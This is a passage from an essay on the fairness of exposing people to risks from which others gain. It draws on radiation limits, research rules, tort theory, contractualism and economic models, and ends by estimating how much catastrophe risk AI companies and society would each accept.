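These formulas are a committee's proposal, and Dutch law on chemical plants matches them only loosely. The legal limit for new homes near a plant is 1 in a million a year, which fits β = 0.01. The guideline for accidents that kill many people fits β = 0.03 and would be nine times stricter at 0.01. The law sets the individual limit by location, assuming an unprotected person who is always there, so a household that earns its whole income at the plant gets the same protection as one next door that earns nothing from it.

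### Children in research, and British workers

American rules on research with children explicitly distinguish studies by who benefits, though they give no formula. The rules (45 CFR part 46, subpart D) apply to research that the Department of Health and Human Services funds or conducts. Their starting point is minimal risk, meaning harm or discomfort no greater than in ordinary daily life or a routine examination.

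If a study offers a child a prospect of direct benefit, an ethics board may approve more than minimal risk, with no fixed upper limit. The expected benefit must justify the risk, and the balance of benefit and risk must be at least as good for the child as that of the available alternatives. For example, a board could approve an experimental chemotherapy with dangerous side effects for a child whose leukaemia has returned.

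If the child has no prospect of benefiting from the study, the board may approve only a minor increase over minimal risk. The research must also be likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition the child has, and the procedures must resemble what a child with that condition would go through anyway. An extra blood sample might qualify, but a toxic drug would not, however many future patients it might help. The head of the department must decide on anything riskier, after consulting experts and the public.

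The rules on permission are stricter when a study offers the child no benefit. One parent's permission can be enough when the child may benefit, but both must normally agree when a study poses more than minimal risk and offers the child nothing. A board can even let researchers go ahead without the child's agreement if the study offers an important health benefit that is not available elsewhere. Lack of choice therefore cannot explain why children who stand to gain nothing face a lower ceiling on risk, since more people can refuse on their behalf. That lower ceiling is the clearest sign in any of these rules that benefit counts for something by itself, although the phrase "a minor increase" gives no idea of how much.

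Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work and many industrial hazards, sets different upper limits on risk for workers and the public. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) says workers should normally face no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". TU Delft estimates that a lifetime at the workers' limit shortens life by about three years on average, and a lifetime at the public's limit by about four months.

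Below these limits, companies must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE regards a risk of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both workers and the public.

The British figures are close to ICRP's. On the usual assumption about cancer risk from radiation, a year at ICRP's limit of 20 mSv for workers carries a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and a year at its 1 mSv limit for the public carries about 1 in 20,000. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the two sets of limits were independent, because HSE first worked out its limits for nuclear power stations, where radiation standards were already in force.

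### How much of the difference is due to benefit?

ICRP's bands combine benefit with other differences between radiation workers and the public, so the people who gain are mostly the ones with training and individual monitoring. A worker benefits by earning a wage, but has also chosen the job and trained for it, wears a badge that measures the dose, and can resign. None of this applies to someone who lives near the plant. Workers are also adults, while the public includes children, who according to ICRPaedia are on average two to three times as sensitive to radiation.

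All these differences are reasons to set a looser limit for the worker, so the wage can account for at most the full factor of twenty, and may account for much less. The same is true of the British factor of ten. A regulator who considered only choice and training, not who profits, could have set the same limits.

Under some of ICRP's rules, consent can raise a person's dose limit considerably even if they gain nothing themselves. Volunteers in medical research may not benefit from it, yet ICRP lets their dose rise with the study's value to society. The dose can be under 0.1 mSv if that value is minor, up to 1 mSv if it is intermediate, 1 to 10 mSv if it is moderate, and more than 10 mSv if it is substantial. A volunteer in an important study can therefore receive over ten times the public limit solely for the benefit of others. Informed rescuers have no dose limit when they are saving lives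 and the benefit to others outweighs their own risk.

A personal benefit without consent doesn't seem to have the same effect. When a patient comes home after treatment with a radioactive drug, their small child has as much to gain from the recovery as any adult in the house. But ICRP limits the child's dose to 1 mSv a year, the same as a casual visitor's, while an adult caring for the patient may receive 5 mSv per episode. This is partly because children are more sensitive to radiation, so the example isn't conclusive either.

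When authorities set radiation limits, practical constraints can override both who benefits and who chose the risk. People near a damaged reactor gain nothing from the accident and did not choose it, yet authorities may plan for doses of up to 100 mSv because evacuation does harm too.

The Dutch table has the same difficulty. Climbing, motorcycling and driving all bring a "direct benefit", but their β falls from 100 to 1. Voluntariness can explain some of that fall, but not the part between climbing and motorcycling, which are labelled equally voluntary. Flooding and the factory are the only involuntary hazards that differ in benefit, and β falls by a factor of ten between them. It would be rash to treat that factor as the effect of benefit, because it comes from a single pair of hazards, benefit is labelled rather than measured, and the factory's β reproduces a limit that Dutch regulators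 already used.

### What people accept and what they put up with

The Dutch committee assumed that accident statistics reflect the risks society has decided to accept. This approach, known as revealed preference, goes back to the engineer Chauncey Starr. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr argued that society had used trial, error and correction to find acceptable balances between a technology's benefits and its harms to society. If so, past accident rates would show how much risk people accept for a given benefit.

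Starr estimated the risk of death and the monetary benefit of various activities. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as skiing, by what the average participant spent, and that of involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, by their contribution to a person's income. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his three results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People seemed to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks. Acceptable risk seemed to rise roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

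Otway and Cohen fitted curves to the same data and got different answers. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit, so twice the benefit corresponded to about 3.5 times the risk. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and the position of the point for natural hazards was arbitrary because it had no benefit figure. Without that point, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, so twice the benefit corresponded to about 64 times the risk. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks could hold at every level of benefit.

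Starr also derived the third power from miners' wages, which rose with the accident rate. But miners would earn most of that wage in a safe mine too. When Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour as ordinary pay, risk rose roughly in proportion to the rest. The benefit of electricity was also uncertain. Starr put it at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen agreed that perceived benefit is clearly related to the risks people take, but thought a simple formula for the relationship was unlikely.

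Even with better data, accident rates would not show whether people agreed to the risk. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby. A family may live beside a refinery because the rent is low, without knowing how often such plants catch fire. Starr partly recognized this when he wrote that acceptance of involuntary risks could arise from "the influence of authorities or dogma".

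Asking people directly avoids some of these difficulties. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues did so in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They recruited 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some rated each item's benefit to society, and others rated its risk of death, giving the lowest item a 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable as it stood, could be higher or should be lower, and by what factor. The researchers divided the average perceived risk by this adjustment to get an acceptable level.

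The perceived current risk of an activity had little relation to its perceived benefit. Half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, and only 40 percent were that its risk was about right, which suggests that this group put up with many existing risks without finding them acceptable. The risk levels the group considered acceptable rose only weakly with perceived benefit. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for between a tenth and a fifth of the variation.

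A repeat of the study did not find that link. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) gave the same 30 items to a more varied group of 75 Americans, recruited online in 2013. The new participants ranked the items for risk and benefit much as the League had done. But this time acceptable risk showed no significant correlation with benefit, and both coefficients were slightly negative. Participants also judged two thirds of the risks acceptable as they were. They gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable if reducing it was not worth the drawbacks, so some participants may have thought the benefits of handguns justified the risk, while others may have thought no restriction was worth its drawbacks. Even asking people directly may therefore not show whether they approve of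 a risk or are resigned to it.

Neither survey tested the criterion, because both asked about benefits to society as a whole and not about who received them. According to Fox-Glassman and Weber, later studies included an uneven distribution of risks and benefits among the traits people rated. It tended to go together with dread, lack of control, and the potential for fatal and catastrophic accidents, all part of one broad factor that researchers call dread risk. *Rating the Risks*, in which students, members of a civic club and experts also rated the 30 items, found that people typically judged voluntary risks to be well known and controllable too. Opinion surveys that use real hazards therefore have much the same problem as the radiation limits, because the effect of who benefits is hard to separate from the effects of other traits. Researchers would do better with invented cases that differ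 only in who gains.

Spouge and Skjong (2015) report in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* that British and American regulators dislike the term "acceptance" because it implies that the people exposed have agreed to the risk, or even approve of it. Many regulators now prefer "tolerable", which better describes a risk imposed on people living near a plant than one a patient has agreed to.

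Specialists chose ICRP's 1 mSv limit deliberately, so it doesn't depend in the same way on what neighbours have put up with. It is evidence of what those specialists thought reasonable for people who gain little. ICRP acknowledges that its dose limits include judgements about society, and that other societies might judge differently.

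## Is it unfair to put people at risk for other people's gain?

Radiation limits and the American rules on research with children both allow less risk to people who gain less, but the people who wrote those rules could be mistaken. The moral argument for treating people this way has four steps:

1. Each person has a claim that others should not endanger them.
2. Others can meet that claim if the person gains enough from the risk, or agrees to it.
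3. A gain to someone else does not meet it.
4. So the less the people at risk gain, the less risk others may impose on them.

Hansson states the claim as a prima facie right, one that holds unless something overrides it. One doubt is that a risk that comes to nothing hurts nobody. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, describes a version of this doubt from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose a toxin in a factory's air makes a quarter of the men who breathe it ill. If each man's constitution already determines whether he will fall ill, three quarters of them were never going to be harmed, and the 25 percent figure reflects only our ignorance of which men are susceptible. Perry still holds that imposing a risk can infringe someone's rights, because people have an interest in being secure from harm as well as in avoiding it. This seems right, since a man who spins the cylinder of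 a revolver and fires at a sleeping stranger has wronged the stranger even if the chamber was empty.

Whether someone "gains enough" depends partly on how that person feels about risk. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, imagines someone who has to break down a neighbour's door to save a person from choking. Kicking the door in will certainly damage it. Blowing it open is easier but has a small chance of burning the house down. The two methods may have the same average loss, but the owner may reasonably mind the explosives much more. Jonker concludes that people who bear a risk should take part in the decision. When they can't, the decision-maker should be especially cautious about losses to the most vulnerable.

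The claim that a gain to someone else doesn't count is the most disputed of the four. It fits how we judge theft, since a thief can't justify taking a bicycle by showing that he rides more than its owner did. But utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, reject the claim when it is applied to risk, and other people make exceptions to it.

The argument also has a gap. If only a person's own gain or agreement can meet their claim against being put at risk, the permitted risk for someone who gains nothing and has not agreed is zero, not just lower. To reach a limit that is low but above zero, we have to add that the claim weakens as the risk shrinks, and that a weak enough claim gives way to other people's interests. Steigleder provides a basis for this by pairing the right against risk with everyone's limited right to act in ways that put others at risk. A person's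 own gain then offsets part of their claim, so a larger risk becomes permissible.

### Could the winners pay, or does nobody lose?

Economists have two tests for a change that helps some people and hurts others. Suppose a plant earns its owner $50,000 a year and gives each of 100 neighbours an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year. Each neighbour would accept that risk for $100 a year, so their combined loss is $10,000 a year.

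A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The owner could pay every neighbour $100 and keep $40,000, so the plant passes, even if the owner never pays anyone. A change passes the Pareto test if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The plant fails this test unless the owner pays the neighbours.

| Payment to each neighbour | Owner's net gain | Each neighbour's net gain | Kaldor–Hicks | Pareto |
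|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | −$100 | Passes | Fails |
| $100 | $40,000 | $0 | Passes | Passes |
| $150 | $35,000 | $50 | Passes | Passes |

The Kaldor–Hicks test resembles the standard risk-benefit analysis that Hansson's polluting factory passed. Under both, a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another. This is not so under the fairness argument, which is closer to the Pareto test. It is looser than the Pareto test in that it may allow a tiny uncompensated risk. It can also be stricter, because someone might think that an owner who pays $100 and keeps the whole surplus has treated the neighbours unfairly.

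A test that uses money also depends on how rich people are. If the neighbours were poor and would settle for $20 each, their combined loss would fall to $2,000, and the plant would look like a better project because it was built near poor people. *VSL vs. the Social Welfare Function Approach* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares this kind of cost-benefit analysis with alternatives, including some that give priority to people who are worse off.

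The Pareto test is ambiguous when the loss is a matter of chance. In any year there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the plant kills one of its neighbours. With payments of $150, everyone is better off at the start of the year. But if someone dies, that person is much worse off at the end of it, and nobody would think the $150 made up for the death.

### A fair exchange of risks

A common objection to the fairness argument is that every useful technology endangers some people who don't use it. Hansson takes this objection seriously, since a rule against putting people at risk unless they get a greater benefit in return would ban cars from Stockholm. A resident gains nothing from a stranger's driving and might be hit by the stranger's car.

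Hansson's answer is to let people exchange risks. If everyone may drive, each resident faces danger from other drivers but can also drive, and most people are better off as a result. The risks exchanged can differ. For example, one person may live near a factory whose product they never buy but use a product from a distant factory, whose neighbours buy from the first factory.

A system of exchange can still treat some people badly. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work, and the class doing that work is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone gains, but hardly anyone would call the arrangement fair. Hansson therefore proposes that others may expose a person to a risk only within a fair system of exchange that leaves that person better off. Each person then has a claim both to benefit and to a fair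 share of the benefits.

The proposal leaves open how large the "system" is. If it includes all of modern life, the proposal would permit almost any hazard, because most people would rather have modern life with the hazard than have neither. A stricter test would be whether the people at risk would be better off if society dropped or restricted this one activity and kept everything else. Under that test, an AI developer couldn't count antibiotics and electric light as benefits to someone who never uses AI, because that person already has them without it.

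The law has long dealt with one-way risks. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that much of the law on compensation for injuries rests on reciprocity. People have a right to compensation when someone injures them through a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they impose in return. A pilot endangers the homeowners below, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot, so the pilot must pay if the plane crashes into a house. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so one owes the other damages only for harm caused by an extra risk, such as careless flying.

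Fletcher used this idea to explain the English case of Rylands v. Fletcher (a different Fletcher), in which water from a new reservoir broke into an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir was legal and its owner was not legally responsible for the contractors' carelessness, but the courts still made the owner pay. Fletcher the theorist thought the owner would have won in a district full of mills and reservoirs, where everyone exposed everyone else to flooding. In his view, these decisions rest on the principle that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk.

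Fletcher contrasted reciprocity with a test of "reasonableness", under which victims bear their own losses if the risk does society more good than harm. Fletcher (1986) later described reciprocity as based on Kantian principles and reasonableness on utilitarian ones.

Fletcher's theory supports the fairness argument less than it first appears to. Its remedy for a one-way risk is compensation, not a ban or a stricter limit, and Fletcher accepted that society may often need to spread risk unequally. The theory also compares only the dangers people impose on each other and does not take into account who benefits. An air ambulance that flies over a remote village and serves only its residents imposes a one-way risk on them, just as a private jet would, but the villagers have much less reason to complain about the ambulance.

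Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, makes a similar point against Fletcher. Slavny finds no compelling moral reason to base liability on reciprocity, and argues that two other considerations override it: how the benefits of the risky activity are distributed, and how far each party could have avoided the risk. If that is right, it matters in itself whether the people who bear a risk also benefit from it. Imposing a risk on people who don't impose a similar one in return may then seem unfair largely because the benefits so often go only to those imposing it.

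### Judging before the event or after it

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is right only if we can justify it to each person individually. We compare one person's reasons for objecting with another's, and never add up the reasons of many people. On this view other people's gains do count, but only one person at a time, so small conveniences for any number of people can't outweigh one person's death.

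Contractualists disagree about when to make the comparison. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so we can expect about 1,000 to die.

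Rüger supposes that full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Beforehand, the risky vaccine is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, compared with 8 for the other. Frick would choose the risky one, because it is what we would choose for any child if we cared only about that child. Someone who compares the complaints of the children who actually end up worse off would choose the other vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg.

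Frick treats the case differently if we know which children will die. A third vaccine would save 999,000 children but would certainly not work for 1,000 others whose names we know. Those 1,000 have no chance of benefiting from the vaccine, so Frick would not use it, although the number of deaths would be about the same.

Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on what we happen to know. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes us choose whether he kills the one in the weakest box or disfigures the other 25, which would lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see who is in the weakest box, Frick's view implies that we should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weakest one. The expected value of each hostage's life is then 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, if the villain kills, and (25 ×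 9.5 + 10) ÷ 26, or about 9.52, if he disfigures. Frick's view now implies that we should let him kill. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do.

In these examples the same people face the risk and stand to gain from it. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) considers a case where they are different people. Ten million people live under flight paths but never fly, and each has a one in a million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm. If we judge the flights beforehand, they are fine, because each person on the ground faces only a tiny risk while each passenger would lose a real benefit from a ban. If we judge them after the accident, they are wrong unless people like Jeb receive enough compensation, because his loss is greater than any passenger's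 would have been.

Endörfer argues that judging by prospects is callous. Giving everyone on the ground 50 cents has the same expected value as giving $500,000 to each person who is hurt. Someone who looks only at prospects has no reason to prefer the second scheme, and could tell Jeb that he was owed nothing beyond the 50 cents.

Judging by the actual losers also has a drawback, because nobody can compensate the dead. Endörfer's view rules out the flights if debris would foreseeably kill someone and stopping the flights would cause no comparable loss. Endörfer accepts this, and suggests that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over residential areas, especially those where people are too poor or unwilling to fly. The philosopher Aaron James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), describes a general dilemma in which judging by outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while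 judging by prospects may differ little from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The two approaches agree more often when lives are at stake on both sides. James's example is that we let ambulances break traffic rules because each of us might one day need one. Endörfer adds that judging by outcomes can also permit this if speeding ambulances save more people than they kill. Judging by outcomes would not permit them to run red lights to deliver medicine for a cold. A gain to someone else may therefore justify a risk of death if that gain is a life saved. This exception to the third step of the fairness argument could matter a great deal for AI, because it could help justify the risks of a model that finds cures but not those of a model that writes advertisements.

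For AI, the choice between prospects and outcomes matters most for disasters that kill some people and spare others, such as an attack on hospital computers, and much less for extinction. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. If each of eight billion people faced a separate 1 percent chance of death, about 80 million would die, and the harm would clearly be foreseeable. If they all shared a 1 percent chance of extinction, each person's risk would be the same, but there would be a 99 percent chance that nobody died, so the harm would fall below Endörfer's threshold. Endörfer allows that we might discount harms below the threshold by their improbability, as Frick does. Both would then compare each person's 1 percent chance of death with what people stand to gain.

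### Should regulators care only about totals?

A supporter of the Kaldor–Hicks test can reply that safety rules are the wrong place to pursue fairness. Regulators should approve whatever produces the greatest total benefit, and the government can use taxes to share it out. People who lose from one project will often gain from the next. The argument is strong when the losses are financial. If a new railway lowers the value of a house by $5,000, a payment of $5,000 can make up the owner's loss.

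Redistribution works less well for fatal risks, because the people who lose most are dead and can't receive transfers. The government could pay everyone at risk in advance, which may be enough for someone who judges fairness by people's prospects. But the Kaldor–Hicks test doesn't require the government to pay anyone, so a regulator who relies on taxes to make a project fair should check that they will.

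The argument that gains and losses even out over time also has limits. Hansson accepts it for road safety, where a policy that lowers expected deaths from 400 a year to 300 will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year. But no number of later decisions can balance out a nuclear war, and the same is true of human extinction.

A more serious objection is that a death is equally bad whoever profits, so giving some deaths extra weight may mean that more people die. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. Sending in the only repairman available would stop it, but he would have a 90 percent chance of dying. Releasing the gas would spare him but give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, or about ten expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to send the repairman, to avoid treating one person unfairly. Many people would think that avoiding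 this unfairness doesn't justify ten expected deaths.

The same problem arises when the difference is in who gains. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety measures for delivery drones. The first would save two bystanders a year, and the second would save three customers. If a bystander's death counts for more than one and a half times a customer's, the government will choose the first measure, and one more person will die each year than under the second. A defender of the fairness argument could avoid this by applying it only to the risks that companies may impose, not to government spending on saving lives. That would solve the drone case but not every case, because a strict limit on companies can also keep a life-saving product off the market.

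### A threshold instead of a veto

The fairness argument would be impractical if it let the person who gains least forbid everything. Hansson points out that requiring everyone's actual consent would create "a society of stalemates", in which one resident could stop another from driving and the second could stop the first from heating a house with coal.

Steigleder avoids this by dividing risks into two classes. A general ban on the first class would restrict people's freedom too much, while general permission for the second would damage people's well-being too much. Anyone who imposes a risk in the second class therefore needs a sufficient reason. Under this approach, someone who gains nothing from a factory might insist that it reduce their yearly risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, but could not insist on zero.

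The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for thresholds of this kind, which Hansson repeats. If stealing a pin violates its owner's rights, a theory of rights has no obvious basis for permitting a small enough probability of harm. Hansson concludes that the number would have to come from outside the theory. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't rule out thresholds. No theory of democracy can show that the voting age should be 18 rather than 17, yet a country has to choose an age. A regulator can choose a limit by considering what additional safety would cost and what the people at risk would gain.

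A threshold for one activity also has to account for the risks from others. A person exposed to a thousand activities that each carry a yearly risk of 1 in a million faces a total yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. For radiation, ICRP addresses this with a limit on a person's total dose.

### Equal exposure and unequal gains

Decision analysts have tried to build fairness into calculations of risk. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, Ralph Keeney noted that large projects such as power plants often put a small group at risk while a different group gets the benefits. But in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), he defined equity by how evenly the risk of death is spread when other things, including people's benefits, are equal.

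Suppose one person has a 20 percent chance of dying and another has none. A regulator could instead give each an independent 10 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way, but splitting the risk makes it possible for both people to die.

| Distribution of risk | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent for one person | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 10 percent for each | 81% | 18% | 1% |

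Sharing the risk equally makes it slightly more likely that nobody dies, but it also makes it possible that both do. Let u(n) be the value we place on an outcome with n deaths. Preferring the equal distribution means that

0.81u(0) + 0.18u(1) + 0.01u(2) > 0.80u(0) + 0.20u(1),

which simplifies to u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1). The second death must therefore count for less than the first. Keeney proved that any such measure based only on the number of deaths must favour gambles in this way if it favours equity. This conflicts with a special aversion to catastrophes, like the one in the Dutch formula that penalises variation in the number of deaths.

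A follow-up survey, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, found that most people chose to avoid catastrophes rather than promote equity, at least among the options it offered. These two aims conflict partly because a count of deaths leaves out who was at risk. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, therefore considered how fairly risk was shared beforehand separately from how fairly deaths were distributed afterwards, and combined both with the loss of life.

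Extinction would be perfectly equal by either measure if everyone had the same chance of dying in it. *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2008) gives an example on a smaller scale. Four passengers on a sinking ship have a lifeboat built for two. They can draw lots for the places, so that exactly two die, or they can all get in and face a 50 percent chance that the boat sinks and kills everyone. Each passenger has a 50 percent chance of death either way. People who want to avoid catastrophes will prefer to draw lots, while people who think it is fairer to share the same fate will prefer that everyone gets in.

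Now suppose all four get in and one of them brings a chest of gold, which raises the chance of sinking from 50 to 51 percent. All four still face the same danger, but the other three have taken on an extra 1 percent chance of death for gold they will never share. The owner's willingness to run the same risk may show that the owner thinks it worth taking, but it gives the others no reason to agree. They would have much less to complain about if the chest held medicine that all four were likely to need.

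## Who gains from frontier AI, and how much risk would each party accept?

The owner of the gold in the lifeboat would accept more risk than the other passengers. A simple formula gives the highest risk each person would accept, and it also applies to AI.

Suppose someone gains an amount b if an AI system goes well and loses an amount l if it causes a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is p, this person's expected gain is (1 − p) × b and their expected loss is p × l. The gain is at least as large as the loss when

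p ≤ b ÷ (b + l).

The right-hand side is the person's acceptance threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which they expect to lose more than they gain.

Both amounts need the same unit. A convenient one is the value a person places on the rest of their own life, so that l = 1 for a catastrophe that kills them.

| Gain if AI goes well (rest of one's life = 1) | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|
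| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 |

When the gain is small, the threshold is almost equal to the gain, so someone who gains half as much will accept about half the risk. Someone who gains nothing will accept no risk, so a regulator who wants a limit above zero has to justify it by something other than that person's self-interest. For a translator who loses work to AI, b is negative even if no catastrophe happens, so AI leaves them worse off however low the probability of catastrophe is.

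The loss can also exceed 1. A parent may consider dying in a catastrophe that also kills their children to be three times as bad as dying alone. With l = 3, a gain of 0.1 justifies a risk of only about 3 percent.

### Why a company may accept more risk than society

Odds make it easier to compare companies with society. The odds of a catastrophe are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By the same reasoning as before, the highest acceptable odds are b ÷ l.

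Let B be society's total gain and L its total loss, so that society's acceptable odds are B ÷ L. A company that gets a share s of the gain and bears a share r of the loss has acceptable odds of

sB ÷ rL = (s ÷ r) × (B ÷ L),

which is s/r times society's.

William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices. Suppose an AI company also keeps 2.2 percent of the value it creates and bears a thousandth of the loss from a catastrophe, in a society that would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The company's share of the gains divided by its share of the losses (s/r) is then 22, so it would accept a probability of about 2.2 percent, 22 times what society would accept, even though nearly all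 the value goes to others.

For human extinction, a group's share of the loss is roughly its share of the people who die. If r is a thousandth, the company's owners, staff and their families number about eight million out of eight billion, which might fit a company whose shares are in many pension funds. If they numbered only 80,000, r would be 1 in 100,000, and the formula would give a threshold of 69 percent. That isn't believable, because each of them would have to value their share of the gain at more than twice the rest of their life, and extra money adds less to a person's life the richer they get. When very few people share the profits, the formula is more reliable for the direction of the bias than for its size.

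In smaller catastrophes, r is low instead because a company can lose no more than it owns, even if it destroys a trillion dollars of other people's property.

A company can also be too cautious. Suppose s is still 2.2 percent, but lawsuits and lost customers would make the company bear a tenth of the loss. It would then accept odds of at most about 1 in 4,500, so it would hold back a product with odds of 1 in 2,000 that society would want. If s and r are equal, the company accepts exactly the risk society would, even if one person owns all of it. So we can't infer recklessness from concentrated profit alone, because the risk a company accepts also depends on r.

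Even a company that wants exactly what society wants may be unfair to some people. Suppose half the population gains 0.002 each and the other half gains nothing. The average gain is 0.001, so society would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the half that gains nothing would not accept any risk.

Competition can further raise the risk a company will accept. Suppose its rivals will create a 5 percent chance of catastrophe whatever it does, and its own model would raise that to 5.1 percent. The company will weigh its whole profit against the extra 0.1 percentage points. If ten companies reason this way, together they add one percentage point. A government that fears a rival's weapons may reason similarly, since its gains from AI include avoiding defeat in a war.

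### How harm to others affects the pace of adoption

A society can start using AI slowly and see what happens, an option the acceptance threshold leaves out because it treats AI as a single gamble to take or refuse. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each use an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology has disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, every sector using the new technology does damage in proportion to how powerful that technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back.

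In the model, every year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will be one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial chance is 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. It is therefore best to begin with the least dangerous sectors and add others later. A sector should switch when

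extra output now > chance that the disaster arrives now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck.

In the example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. If disaster strikes, half the sectors that have switched to the new technology can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best path takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the best path takes almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more powerful technology does more damage, and because a few years' delay is a small loss compared with a long and rich future. This result depends on large damages. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster progress is a reason to adopt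 sooner.

Firms follow the same rule but count only the damage they bear themselves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, this is the square root of the total damage, so if a sector could do damage worth four times its output, its firms would bear damage worth only twice its output. With the slower growth rate, their equations imply that this sector should wait about 40 years before switching, but its firms would switch after about 29.

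Firms in different sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow the platforms' adoption, but it could not make them adopt later than a safer sector in which firms bear more of the damage they cause. A temporary ban on the most dangerous uses could change the order.

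In the model, firms keep the whole value of their output, so s is 1 and any damage they don't count makes them move too fast. Nordhaus's estimate calls that assumption into question. If firms in the sector above kept half the value of their output and bore half the damage, they would wait the full 40 years, as society would want. If they kept only 2.2 percent of the value, as Nordhaus estimated, they would move too fast only if they bore less than 2.2 percent of the damage. It seems likely that they would bear so little in a catastrophe that kills millions, but much less likely when a chatbot gives a customer bad tax advice. However, a bank or hospital that adopts someone else's AI may keep more of the gain than the innovators Nordhaus studied.

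Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. But some harms may appear only with wide use, or with models that nobody has built yet, in which case years without harm would be less reassuring. They further assume that people would trade damage against output at a fixed rate, and note that this may not hold for a risk of extinction.

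The model has a single representative household, which receives all the output and suffers all the damage, so it can show that firms and society want different things, but not that some people gain while others only bear risk.

Parties can also disagree because they estimate p differently. A developer and a regulator might both accept a 1 percent risk, but if the developer thinks the risk is 0.1 percent and the regulator thinks it is 5 percent, only the developer will want to proceed. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that this undermines economists' usual remedy, a tax equal to the expected harm to others, because the regulator can't observe what developers believe. They recommend first deciding whether a system needs a limited trial, then using the results to decide on its release.

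### Who uses AI, and what is it worth to them?

To apply these thresholds to real people, we need to know how much each of them gains. Use is the easiest part to measure. Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from data its products collect, and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. Its estimates for the second quarter of 2026 were 18.8 percent worldwide (about one billion people), 64.3 percent in Singapore and 33.0 percent in the United States, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

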